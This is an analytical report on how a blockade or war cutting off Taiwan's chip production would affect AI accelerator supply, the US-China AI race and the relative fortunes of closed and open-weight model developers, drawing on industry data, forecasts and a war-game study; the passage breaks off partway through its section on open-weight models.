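# How a blockade of Taiwan and the long loss of its leading-edge chips would affect accelerator prices and closed and open-weight AI

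## How AI accelerators are made, and Taiwan's part in it

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that large AI models depend on. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google's TPUs are another. Factories in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims, make or finish most AI accelerators. If a blockade or war removed that output for years, how many accelerators would the world still make, what would they cost, and could AI developers keep building and running their models?

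No blockade has ever cut off Taiwan's chip exports, so analysts can only model the effects or infer them from other shortages. Modelled figures deserve less trust than figures for who makes what today, which analysts can measure. Much of the later argument depends on the fact that an accelerator is assembled from parts made in several countries, and that most of this assembly happens in Taiwan.

### From design to data centre

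Nvidia designs its Blackwell GPUs, a line of accelerators launched in 2024, from its base in California and owns no chip factory. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024), a study by Boston Consulting Group and the US industry's trade body, put the share of the world's chip design market held by companies with US headquarters at 51%. Taiwan also has chip designers, but the four largest designers of accelerators (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) are all American.

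The design then goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names two: Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and South Korea's Samsung. The foundry's factory, or fab, prints the circuits onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, which is later cut into rectangular dies. Blackwell dies come from one of TSMC's "4-nanometre-class" processes. Such labels once gave the size of a feature on the chip, but they now name generations, with smaller numbers for newer ones. A leading-edge chip is a logic chip (one that calculates rather than stores data) from the newest of these generations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's fabrication at 3 to 5 nanometres (nm), the range that today's main accelerators use.

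Most of that work takes place in Taiwan, but TSMC's plant near Phoenix, Arizona, now makes Blackwell wafers in volume. Taiwan's fabs also rely on foreign machines. According to Varadarajan and colleagues, American, Japanese and European companies take 91% of the revenue from chipmaking equipment, and a single European company has 87% of the market for lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on wafers.

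Most of the memory in AI accelerators is made outside Taiwan. A Blackwell GPU carries eight stacks of DRAM memory chips, known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK hynix and Samsung make their HBM in South Korea. They had 50% and 33% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by SamMobile (2026). Most of the remaining 17% belongs to Micron, an American company whose fabs for HBM are in Taiwan and Japan, so Taiwan's share of HBM production must be well under a fifth. Taiwan's own memory maker, Nanya, is a minor producer even of ordinary DRAM, with 2% of that market according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*.

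The processor and memory are still separate parts at this stage, and neither is useful alone. A bare processor die has contacts too fine for an ordinary circuit board. It also holds only about a hundred megabytes of data, while a large model's weights (its learned numbers) can fill hundreds of gigabytes. The processor must reread much of the weights each time the model produces a piece of a word. Over circuit-board wiring, the data would arrive so slowly that the arithmetic units would be idle most of the time. HBM avoids this because it sits millimetres from the processor and exchanges data over more than a thousand lines per stack. Wiring that dense needs a special layer, the interposer, under both the processor and the memory, and a die designed for HBM has no other route to its working memory.

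Advanced packaging joins the pieces. TSMC's main method is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), named for the order of its layers. The chips go onto the interposer, which goes onto a substrate, a small board that connects the package to the server. For Blackwell, the process joins two very large processor dies, which have to work as one, to the eight memory stacks.

Accelerator production depends most heavily on Taiwan at the packaging stage. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, a 2026 Tom's Hardware article that traces Blackwell's route, places all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity on the island. Even a die made in Arizona travels some 7,000 miles to Taiwan for packaging before it can go into an American server. The plants are spread out, though. *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美*, Zhao Ying's July 2026 article on TSMC's expansion, lists advanced packaging sites in six places, from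 Taoyuan in the north to Tainan in the south.

It is fair to say that Taiwan packages nearly all AI accelerators, but an exact percentage would be guesswork. TSMC cannot meet demand for this packaging, and TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) reports that overflow orders are going to SPIL, Amkor and Intel. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, forecast that 28% of the world's CoWoS-type capacity in 2026 would be "CoWoS-like", meaning comparable processes under other names. But SPIL is also Taiwanese, so much of the overflow probably stays on the island. New packaging plants in the United States will not start production before 2028.

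Ordinary packaging, such as putting a cheap chip in a plastic case, is done in quite different places from advanced packaging, so figures that combine the two are misleading. Varadarajan and colleagues found that mainland China and Taiwan together had nearly 60% of all assembly, test and packaging capacity, and Southeast Asia had about another fifth.

After packaging, contract manufacturers mount the GPUs on boards, which go into trays and then into racks. One standard Nvidia Blackwell system is liquid-cooled and links 72 GPUs with 36 conventional processors. The main assemblers include Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn) and Wistron, both Taiwanese companies with factories in several countries. Taiwan's share of this step is hard to estimate because the location of a company's headquarters is a poor guide to where it assembles racks. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from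 customers headquartered in Taiwan, in the year to January 2026, was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Foxconn and Wistron are setting up plants in Texas for rack assembly, which is surely the easiest to move of the steps Taiwan dominates.

The racks go into data centres, many of which belong to hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest clouds, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Customers headquartered in the United States provided 69% of Nvidia's revenue in the same year.

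Buyers who switch to another brand of accelerator still depend on Taiwan. TrendForce expects servers with custom chips, such as Google's and Amazon's, to make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026, according to the industry association SEMI. These chips also need HBM and advanced packaging, and their designers compete with Nvidia for the same production lines.

Accelerators are used for both training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its weights over weeks or months on thousands of accelerators. Inference, also called serving, runs the finished model for users. Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that a developer pays for training before knowing what the model will earn, then keeps paying to deploy and update it. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's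 leading models, keeps the weights, so everyone else uses the model through a service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it themselves if they have the hardware.

Compute means the computing capacity available for either job. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. The installed fleet is every accelerator already delivered and working in a data centre. Cutting off Taiwan would stop most additions to that fleet, but the existing chips would keep running.

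### Why the published shares differ

The claim that Taiwan makes "over 90%" of the world's advanced chips goes back to a 2021 report by the same trade body and consultancy. On its page about that report, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) gave Taiwan 92% of manufacturing capacity below 10 nm and South Korea the other 8%. The 2024 study by Varadarajan and colleagues gives Taiwan 69% and South Korea 31% as of 2022, and forecasts 47% for Taiwan in 2032. In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics used 2024 data to estimate Taiwan's share at 62% of the most advanced logic capacity and 31% of less advanced logic. Its estimate draws partly on the 2024 study, so the 62% is more an update of the 69% than an independent check on it.

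The estimates differ partly because of which processes they count. "Below 10 nm" includes processes that were in phones by 2018 as well as those that make today's accelerators. SIA's summary of the 2024 study reserves "leading-edge" for 5 nm and smaller and uses "advanced" for everything under 10 nm. Tom's Hardware noted that the 2022 figures excluded Intel's large American output on its "Intel 7" process because it was still classed as 10 nm. Including it would have lowered Taiwan's 69% share.

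Other figures measure TSMC's share rather than Taiwan's. TSMC had 69.9% of world foundry revenue in 2025, according to TrendForce data in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). That share includes older processes and chips TSMC makes abroad. Zeng (2026), of the market researcher IDC, expects TSMC to have 44% in 2026. This figure is much lower only because IDC counts a wider market, including companies that manufacture their own designs. Epoch AI's 90% is also TSMC's share. So "over 90%" is out of date for Taiwan's share of capacity below 10 nm, but roughly right for TSMC's share at 3 to 5 nm.

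For accelerators, Taiwan's share of packaging matters most, because dies made in Korea or Arizona would have almost nowhere to be packaged if the island were lost. The 62% figure is not Taiwan's share of accelerators, and losing the island would remove more than 62% of them.

Epoch AI estimated how many chips the four big accelerator designers produced in 2025, used die sizes and defect rates to convert that number into the three main inputs (logic wafers, memory and packaging), and compared the results with world supply. By its estimate, the four designers used over 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of HBM by value, but only about 12% of 3 to 5 nm logic, or roughly 400,000 of some 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. The rest of the wafers went into phones, PCs and other products.

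If processor dies ran short in a crisis, it is fairly safe to infer that governments or high bidders could divert leading-edge wafers from phones to accelerators. They could not get much more advanced packaging this way, because accelerators already use nearly all of it. Memory is equally short, but most of it comes from Korea.

These are estimates based on revenue, because the companies do not publish unit sales, and the market has changed since. TSMC could package perhaps 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2025. Zeng reports that it has since raised its target to 125,000, alongside 165,000 wafers a month of 3 nm logic. Logic has also become scarce. In September 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) described shortages of 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity, with Nvidia and Apple taking the most. Newer accelerators are moving to 3 nm, where they compete directly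 with phone chips for capacity, so there may be less spare logic capacity than the 2025 numbers imply. This makes less difference to the effects of a blockade than it might seem, because most of both the logic production and the packaging is in Taiwan.

### What a quarantine, a blockade and a war would each stop

In a quarantine, China would inspect or turn back some ships and aircraft travelling to or from Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics describes a version in which Beijing declares that Chinese customs law applies to the surrounding waters, and its coast guard stops selected vessels. Fabs would keep working, but cargo would arrive late, and China could choose which shipments to delay.

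A blockade would stop nearly all traffic in both directions. Taiwan could not export finished GPUs or import Korean memory, American-made dies, chemicals, spare parts or the fuel its power stations burn. Even undamaged packaging plants would soon run out of components.

A war could also damage the fabs themselves. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial areas, and Bloomberg's economists think some damage to fabs may be unavoidable even if China aims carefully. Cyberattacks or severed cables could cut off the fabs' utilities, and engineers might refuse to go to work under bombardment. Fighting would also disrupt ports in Japan and South Korea, which would disrupt the supply of memory and materials to any packaging lines elsewhere.

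How long the loss lasts depends on whether Taiwan's fabs are lost or only their shipments. The effect would be muted in the first weeks, because GPUs that had already left the island would keep reaching data centres. Epoch AI estimates that fabrication takes place about sixteen weeks before an accelerator ships, and packaging about eight. If the fabs came through a blockade intact, recovery could begin as soon as it lifted, though Bloomberg Economics expects that idle plants could need months to restart exports. If the fabs were lost, recovery would take much longer, since a new fab can take upwards of five years to bring into production, according to Varadarajan and colleagues, even in peacetime with equipment already on order.

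Taiwan's chips would therefore be missing for several years only if the blockade itself lasted for years or the plants were seriously damaged. Current buyers could also lose the output if the fabs survived but came under Chinese control. Washington might then extend its export controls to the island, and the chips that Taiwan could still make would go to different buyers.

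## Would AI development stall or continue? Two opposing views

Nearly everyone who has written about losing Taiwan's chips expects AI development to slow down, but they disagree about how much. Some expect a stall, in which developers would get so few new accelerators for years that their best models would hardly improve. Others expect developers to keep building better models, though more slowly, with the hardware they already have and whatever other countries can make.

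Neither view is backed by much modelling, and most of the available numbers are personal judgements. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post written between mid-2025 and mid-2026, points out that AI forecasts usually leave out a Taiwan war, and that the few discussions of how one would affect AI were more than two years old at the time.

### The case for a stall

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated a 30% chance that war would delay transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) past 2043. They meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, a much higher standard than being very capable.

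A bleaker version appeared in a 2022 newsletter and podcast, around the time of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The guests, a technology-policy director at the American chip industry's trade body and a researcher in engineering and public policy, expected data centres to stop growing almost at once, because cloud companies would have only the chips they already owned.

At its strongest, the case has five premises.

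1. A war would remove most of Taiwan's output for a long time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the supply for AI to be "drastically reduced for many years" after a typical invasion. In early 2026, Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* added that AI's dependency in Taiwan "can be easily destroyed by Chinese missiles", even without an invasion.
2. China could not capture the fabs and simply run them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who said that the plants depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, spare parts and software.
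3. No other company has capacity to spare. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that one cloud company had named "silicon from TSMC" as its bottleneck. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected chip prices to "skyrocket".
4. Replacing the capacity takes years. Wei puts the time to build a fab at two to three years, and Stratechery notes that getting a chip to work on a new process also takes years.
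5. AI progress needs a steady supply of new accelerators. Sanders argued in 2023 that even if AI did researchers' work for nothing, a shortage of GPUs would still limit their experiments.

If all five hold, the best models would improve very little until someone rebuilt the missing capacity.

The premise about captured fabs is probably the safest. Taiwan's fabs depend on foreign machines, and the podcast guests pointed out that engineers from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, work alongside TSMC's own. ASML would be very unlikely to keep sending them after an invasion. The Taiwanese engineers matter even more. Much of TSMC's advantage comes from its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, which depends on closely guarded know-how. Some Taiwanese engineers might leave for fabs abroad, and those who stayed might not work willingly for an occupier.

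*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* largely agrees, but says China might pick up some expertise or technology even from ruined plants. China also has its own chip engineers and toolmakers, so captured fabs might eventually produce some chips. Buyers elsewhere would gain little unless a peace settlement gave them access to those chips.

### What the 30% means

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, and a chance of about 75% that such a war would delay transformative AGI past their paper's deadline. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance that a war causes such a delay.

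War was one of ten hurdles in the paper. The others included inventing the right algorithms, cutting the cost of running AI to below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker, and avoiding heavy regulation, pandemics and depressions. The product of all ten probabilities was 0.4%. Removing the risk of war would have raised that only to about 0.6%, so readers can infer very little about Taiwan from the "<1%" in the title.

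The 30% is also the chance that AGI misses the forecast's deadline, which is a weaker claim than that AI development stalls. Critics asked in 2023 whether the authors thought a war would make AGI impossible. Sanders replied that they did not, and that losing TSMC would probably delay it by "a handful of years". The effect of such a delay on the forecast depends on when AGI was otherwise due. If it was equally likely to arrive in any of the last ten years before the deadline, a five-year delay would make it miss the deadline in half of cases, which matches the even odds Sanders gave in the same exchange. If it was due by 2032, the same delay would still leave it before the deadline.

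Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that anyone who expects AGI soon should lower the odds of derailment. Since 2023, AI has advanced far faster than their paper allowed for. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario, have median dates for superintelligence in the 2030s, but their models still give a substantial probability that it arrives before 2030. On those dates, a 75% chance of derailment looks much too high. The delay would be no shorter, though, and would hurt a developer in 2027 just as badly.

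The 40% estimate has held up better. When the same post appeared, traders on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan at around 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Play-money forecasts are weak evidence, and the post's author thought the 22% a bit high, but 40% over two decades does not look alarmist in comparison.

### Fifteen years or twenty months

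Estimates of the delay vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives two. The 2022 newsletter predicted that world microprocessor production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". Another report estimated that TSMC's rivals would need 20 months to catch up.

The 15-year figure is hard to defend now. It was based on the argument that replacing Taiwan's industry would take trillions of dollars and that engineers elsewhere would need decades to relearn the work. One of the podcast guests thought the world would end up at least a decade behind. At the time, TSMC had no working leading-edge fab in the United States. Its Arizona plant now makes Blackwell wafers in volume, so some of the know-how already exists outside Taiwan. The newsletter also claimed that Samsung and Intel could not make chips at all without supplies from Taiwan, which would take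 years to replace. This would matter a great deal if true, but the newsletter cited only specialised materials in general and did not show which ones would stop a Korean or American fab.

Twenty months is too optimistic if it means the time until supply recovers. A rival that matched TSMC's best process would need enough factories to replace its volume, and Wei expects even one fab to take longer than that to build. TSMC plans to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on equipment and plants in 2026. Wei expects this spending to add almost nothing to output that year, a little in 2027, and much more in 2028 and 2029. A crash programme that began on the first day of a blockade would face a similar wait and have to do without many of TSMC's engineers.

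### The case for a slowdown

No single work argues the opposing case in full. Parts of it appear in replies to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders in 2023 and in more recent writing that is mostly about other subjects.

1. Other foundries could make usable processor dies. One critic of the 2023 paper put Samsung about one generation behind TSMC and Intel about two. Stratechery, quoting an earlier article of its own, describes Intel as not fully caught up but "at least in the ballpark".
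2. The accelerators already in data centres would keep working, and there are a great many of them. Another critic thought in 2023 that the world probably had enough chips to reach AGI by 2043 without any further increase in production.
3. Software would keep improving on the same hardware. The *AI 2027* forecast attributes about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more compute.
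4. Companies and governments would steer the remaining chips towards AI. This premise has no named holder. It is an inference from how profitable accelerators are and how much governments care about them.

If these hold, developers would release better models more slowly, and would not have to wait for Taiwan's capacity to return.

Of the four premises, the one about rival foundries has drawn the most public debate. Sanders answered the critic by listing what a switch to Samsung would involve. Nvidia would have to bid for Samsung's capacity, and Samsung would have to work out which existing customers it could drop. Engineers would then adapt the GPU to Samsung's design rules, which set the shapes and spacing its process can print. They would make new masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern, and work through the early batches, in which many chips are faulty. To return to its old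 volume, Nvidia would also need new fabs, because Apple and TSMC's other customers would be looking for another manufacturer at the same time. Investors might hesitate to fund those fabs without knowing whether the conflict would spread or end.

The critic also said that Nvidia had been using Samsung only a year or so earlier. That was true of its gaming cards, but TSMC made the A100, Nvidia's main data-centre accelerator of the period.

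Sanders's list leaves out advanced packaging, which may be the bigger obstacle because nearly all the plants that do it are in Taiwan. Being "a generation behind" in fabrication is therefore a poor guide to how many finished accelerators a rival could deliver.

The premise about the installed fleet is better supported, at least for the first years. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) examined how an energy shock would affect AI and tentatively concluded that existing data centres were unlikely to shut down. Electricity for an H100 costs about $1,000 a year, while renting one out brings in over $15,000, so owners would have a strong incentive to keep it running. Iran is only a partial comparison, because that war left the chip factories intact and owners could still replace what broke. The 2023 critic's remark about having enough chips "without further scaling up production"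 also assumes that production continues, which in 2023 meant production in Taiwan.

Under the software premise, if algorithms and compute each supply half of progress, and compute stops growing while algorithms improve at their usual rate, progress continues at half speed. Algorithms would have to improve twice as fast to make up the whole loss. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a forum post that borrows the *AI 2027* figures, extends this reasoning to a simulation of two fictional companies racing towards superintelligence (ASI) after an invasion in March 2026. Because the simulation assumes that development would continue, it isn't evidence for that view.

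The weak point is the assumption that algorithms would improve at their usual rate. Researchers test new algorithms by training models, which takes accelerators. Sanders thought the need for accelerators would hold back even automated researchers, but one of the paper's critics thought AI that could do research would speed up progress enormously, even if it could do no physical work. This disagreement has become more important since 2023 because AI now does far more of the research.

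Sanders doubted in 2023 that Nvidia could steer Samsung's production lines towards AI by outbidding Apple, which was making about $10 billion a month in profit and would lose it without chips. That assumption is out of date, because Nvidia and Apple now take the largest shares of TSMC's scarce capacity, and Epoch AI puts Nvidia's gross margin at 70–75%. On a GPU that sells for $40,000, Nvidia would pay its suppliers about $10,000, so it has plenty of room to offer more. Higher bids would do little to ease the packaging shortage, though.

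### Could a war speed AI up?

A few people have argued that a war might hasten AI. One critic of the 2023 paper complained that it counted events that could delay AGI but ignored those that could hasten it. The critic suggested three such events and gave each a 5% chance: an international race like the one to build nuclear weapons, an investment boom, and an expensive early AI that made key discoveries. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. That alone would raise the paper's headline figure from 0.4% to about 14%. Sanders called it very reasonable to include such events.

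However, a race would not produce accelerators by itself. In *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a small play-money market that weighs military research spending against the damage to chip supply, traders gave an 18% chance that war would bring AGI sooner. Military money would advance AI most if governments spent it on algorithms or took over existing data centres, since new factories would take years to help.

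One critic of the paper made a better argument, that if the world built enough fabs to make AGI cheap, many of them would be outside Taiwan, so a war there would do less harm. Sanders conceded that this might make the estimate too high. Taiwan's share of advanced logic capacity has since fallen, which supports the critic on fabrication, but events do not yet support the critic on packaging.

### The facts in dispute

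Both camps accept that a war would cut supply, that most existing accelerators would survive it, and that new factories take years to build. They disagree on four factual questions.

1. How long would Taiwan's output be missing? A stall requires an outage of several years. If a settlement reopened undamaged plants within a year, the fleet would hardly have time to age. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that China and the United States might bargain over the plants, which could restore supply sooner but on different terms.
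2. How many accelerators could the rest of the world still make? The answer depends on packaging and memory as well as on dies, and on whether Korean and American fabs could manage without Taiwanese materials.
3. How long would the installed fleet last? If accelerators fail or wear out within a few years and nobody can replace them, total compute would shrink during a long outage. If they last much longer, developers could keep training on them until new factories opened.
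4. How much does progress depend on new chips? Those who expect a stall think that better algorithms come largely from experiments on ever more compute. Those who expect a slowdown think that researchers, and increasingly AI systems, could keep finding improvements on a fleet that had stopped growing.

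## Who would lose most? The views on America and China, and on closed and open-weight developers

A war that slowed AI everywhere could still strengthen one country, or one kind of developer, relative to its rivals. Writers on Taiwan disagree about whether the United States or China would fall behind. A similar question is whether closed or open-weight developers would. The two questions overlap because the leading closed models are American and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

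### Why America might lose more

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an invasion of Taiwan would set Western AI back far more than Chinese AI, and might even give China a decisive lead. The West has far better access to advanced chips today, but those chips come from Taiwan. China would have its own chip industry to rely on, on which it spends about as much every year as the entire budget of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that subsidises domestic fabs.

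They also expect AI agents to take over much skilled work. A country's economic strength would then depend on how many chips it had to run those agents, as well as on how good its models were. If so, a shortage would hurt America even if its models remained the best.

However, China's spending is weak evidence of how many chips it can make. It shows how much Beijing wants to replace foreign accelerators, but Chinese companies can only use what their fabs produce, and Hendrycks and colleagues give no figure for that output.

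Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, give a better explanation of why the loss might hurt America more than China. AI needs data, algorithms and computing power. China has over 1.1 billion internet users to supply data and nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, and its best models were only a few months behind America's when the paper was written. America's narrow lead comes largely from better chips made in Taiwan. A blockade would therefore take away America's one clear advantage but leave China its data and researchers.

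The "silicon shield" in Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's title is the idea that China won't attack Taiwan because it needs the island's chips. American export controls have weakened this deterrent by cutting China off from the best chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. They argue that until then, Beijing has a shrinking window in which an attack would do the most harm to American AI.

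They don't predict that China will act on this. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is political and much older than the AI race, China's economy is fragile, and its army has little combat experience. Its leaders may also think that Americans exaggerate how soon very powerful AI will arrive. These points bear on whether China would attack, but they don't affect the argument about who would lose more.

Ben Thompson made much the same point about export controls in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025). Washington barred Huawei, China's main designer of accelerators, from TSMC in 2020. Huawei turned to SMIC, a Chinese foundry, which makes its Ascend accelerators on an older 7 nm process. Thompson thinks these chips could run trained models well enough, since running them often depends more on memory speed than processor speed. He also thinks China can make up for some of the chips'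 inefficiency by building more data centres and power stations. American companies have no similar alternative. Even Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which design their own accelerators, have TSMC make them.

That gap in dependence may still be growing. According to Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis*, TSMC's Taiwanese plants supply nearly all of America's demand for compute, and until recent years they supplied nearly all of China's too. In September 2026, Sherry Hsiao reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that Chinese regulators were considering a rule barring companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using any foreign foundry. On the American side, Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system depends on 150 partners in Taiwan, and OpenAI has chosen TSMC to make its first chip.

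### Why America might still keep its lead

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* makes the opposing argument, based on China's own need for foreign chips. Chinese developers use both legally bought and smuggled Nvidia accelerators, most of which come from Taiwan. If war broke out, Washington would almost certainly stop the sales and crack down on the smuggling. China would then have to rely on its own production, which the post describes as not very competitive. The United States would still have TSMC's Arizona fab and whatever Intel could make.

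The author also considers what might happen if each country disabled the other's fabs, perhaps with China using cyberattacks and America retaliating. Both countries might then stop making chips, and America's larger existing stock could give it the advantage. But a war might not go that far. The author thinks Chinese fabs would have a good chance of surviving if AI was not the war's main cause, and is "pretty uncertain" about which country would come out ahead.

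There is decent evidence that China is short of chips. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that the country had limited computing power, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models, had to delay a release because it lacked compute. Neither problem should have arisen if domestic chips were already good and plentiful enough. But the shortage could also mean that a blockade would hurt China less, because companies that already work with few foreign chips have fewer to lose.

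How many chips Chinese developers have to lose depends partly on American policy. In early 2026 the American government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 accelerator to China. Thompson welcomed this in Stratechery, and would also let Chinese companies order from TSMC directly, so that Beijing had a strong reason to leave the company's plants alone. More sales would increase China's losses from a blockade. The rule on foreign foundries that Chinese regulators are considering would have the opposite effect.

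Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, puts Taiwan's share of China's chip imports at up to 60%. That figure covers chips of every kind, so it is more useful for judging the damage to Chinese industry as a whole than the damage to Chinese AI.

A settlement could also change the result. The forum post warns that China might use a blockade, or the seizure of some outlying islands, to extract concessions without a full invasion. America might agree to loosen its export controls, or even let China have technology from TSMC or ASML. China could then gain ground in AI even if Taiwan's plants survived and America was receiving chips again.

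### Losing more chips and losing the lead

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing which country would lose more new chips with which would have more compute afterwards. America could lose far more new chips than China and still have more compute for years, because it would start with a much larger stock.

If America's fleet is R times the size of China's and stops growing, while China's multiplies by g each year, China catches up after ln R ÷ ln g years. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* gives its fictional American company about nine times as much compute as its Chinese rival in May 2025. At that ratio, used here only as an illustration, China would catch up in about 1.4 years if its compute grew fivefold each year, 3.2 years if it doubled, and 5.4 years if it grew by half. Any American production outside Taiwan would lengthen these times.

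China's growth rate therefore matters a great deal, and the post's simulation largely assumes it. The post says an invasion would leave both countries with only their domestic chips, but in its code the invasion cuts the American company's new supply to as little as an eighteenth, while the Chinese company's compute keeps growing fivefold each year.

The simulation is still useful for showing how the result depends on how much progress extra compute brings. In one version, progress is proportional to compute. If the invasion comes in November 2026, the two companies draw level in late 2028, even though the American government has given its leading company the compute of its domestic rivals. In the other version, progress rises only with the square root of compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed of progress. China's rapid growth in compute then matters less, and the American company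 keeps its lead. If Chinese spies steal its model, the lead shrinks to eight months, or to three if the invasion comes in March 2026.

Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that America would lose more of its expected supply than China would, at least while it relies so heavily on Taiwan. They also claim that China could take a decisive lead, but that would require Chinese production to grow quickly for several years, and they don't show that it would.

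### What players did in a war game

Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about an AI race, provides some evidence on how people might behave in such a conflict. Small teams play the American and Chinese governments and large AI companies. Over a series of turns, they recruit researchers, spy on each other, make treaties and compete to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

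In around a third of the most recent games, compute was the main factor in China's actions towards Taiwan, and the Chinese military invaded and seized TSMC's plants. This set American and other Western AI companies back significantly. In some games, China gained compute by getting the plants running again. Across all the games, disrupting chip supplies tended to slow AI without stopping it, and a conflict over Taiwan mattered but usually didn't decide who won.

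A game of this kind can show which moves tempt people when they have a rival's goals and limited time. The invasions give some support to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's worry about China's incentives. So does the fact that in quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader. Most of the games included players who worked in AI or were training to, so the moves were not those of complete novices.

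It cannot show how likely an invasion is, and it is poor evidence of who would lose more. The American teams slowed down because the game's rules and the facilitators' rulings required it. The facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They don't say how many games count as "the most recent". The players were mostly from Europe and the United States, and many found it harder to play Chinese leaders than Western ones.

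Two assumptions in the games may also have exaggerated America's relative loss. Players could restart captured fabs, which would be very difficult without foreign engineers and supplies. The games assumed that TSMC's Arizona plant would start production in 2026 or 2027, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues feared it might not start until 2028. The plant was making 4 nm chips by 2025, although they still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging.

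### How scarcity could favour closed developers

Most conclusions about closed and open-weight developers are inferences from how each gets its hardware and money. Both would be worse off in a long shortage, so "gain" here means winning a larger share of users or pulling further ahead in the quality of new models.

Closed developers would start with better access to chips. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed in 2024 that rich companies were racing to buy as many GPUs as possible, and doubted that start-ups could keep up without a large partner. OpenAI was partnered with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Google and Amazon. Such partners have supply agreements and long relationships with chip designers, and some design accelerators themselves. If deliveries fell sharply, suppliers would probably supply these customers first. A small laboratory that rents GPUs by the month could find that its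 cloud provider had none available.

Revenue would also matter. A closed developer is paid whenever someone uses its model. A developer that releases its weights can sell access too, but so can any cloud company that downloads them, and that competition leaves little profit for the next training run. In autumn 2025, when demand for AI computing already exceeded supply, Amazon's chief executive said the company was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could install it, according to Stratechery. A company in that position can afford to pay much more for each additional chip.

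Chip designers might even stop selling their best accelerators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wondered whether Nvidia would keep its chips and rent them out over the cloud if AI became valuable enough. A severe shortage would make that more attractive. Universities and smaller companies that wanted to run open-weight models on their own machines would then have trouble buying these chips.

Governments would probably favour closed developers as well. In a war with China, the US government would want to use the strongest models itself and keep them from China. It could give chips to a closed developer without making the resulting models available to China, whereas a new open-weight model would be available there on the day of its release. In Intelligence Rising, American companies often formed partnerships with the government late in the game, and usually kept control over how they deployed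 their most advanced AI.

Closed developers' advantages have limits. A contract gives a buyer a place in the queue, but a supplier that has lost its factories may have nothing to deliver. Closed developers have also promised customers and investors rapid growth, which would be hard to achieve with a fixed stock of chips. And a government that can direct chips to a company can also take them away for military work.

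### How scarcity could favour open-weight models

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using it whatever happens to its developer. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that public release is irreversible. They mean this as a warning about terrorists who might use a model to make weapons, but the same permanence would help ordinary users in a blockade. A hospital with its own servers could keep running a downloaded model without depending on a company to renew its service, raise its usage limits or keep prices down.

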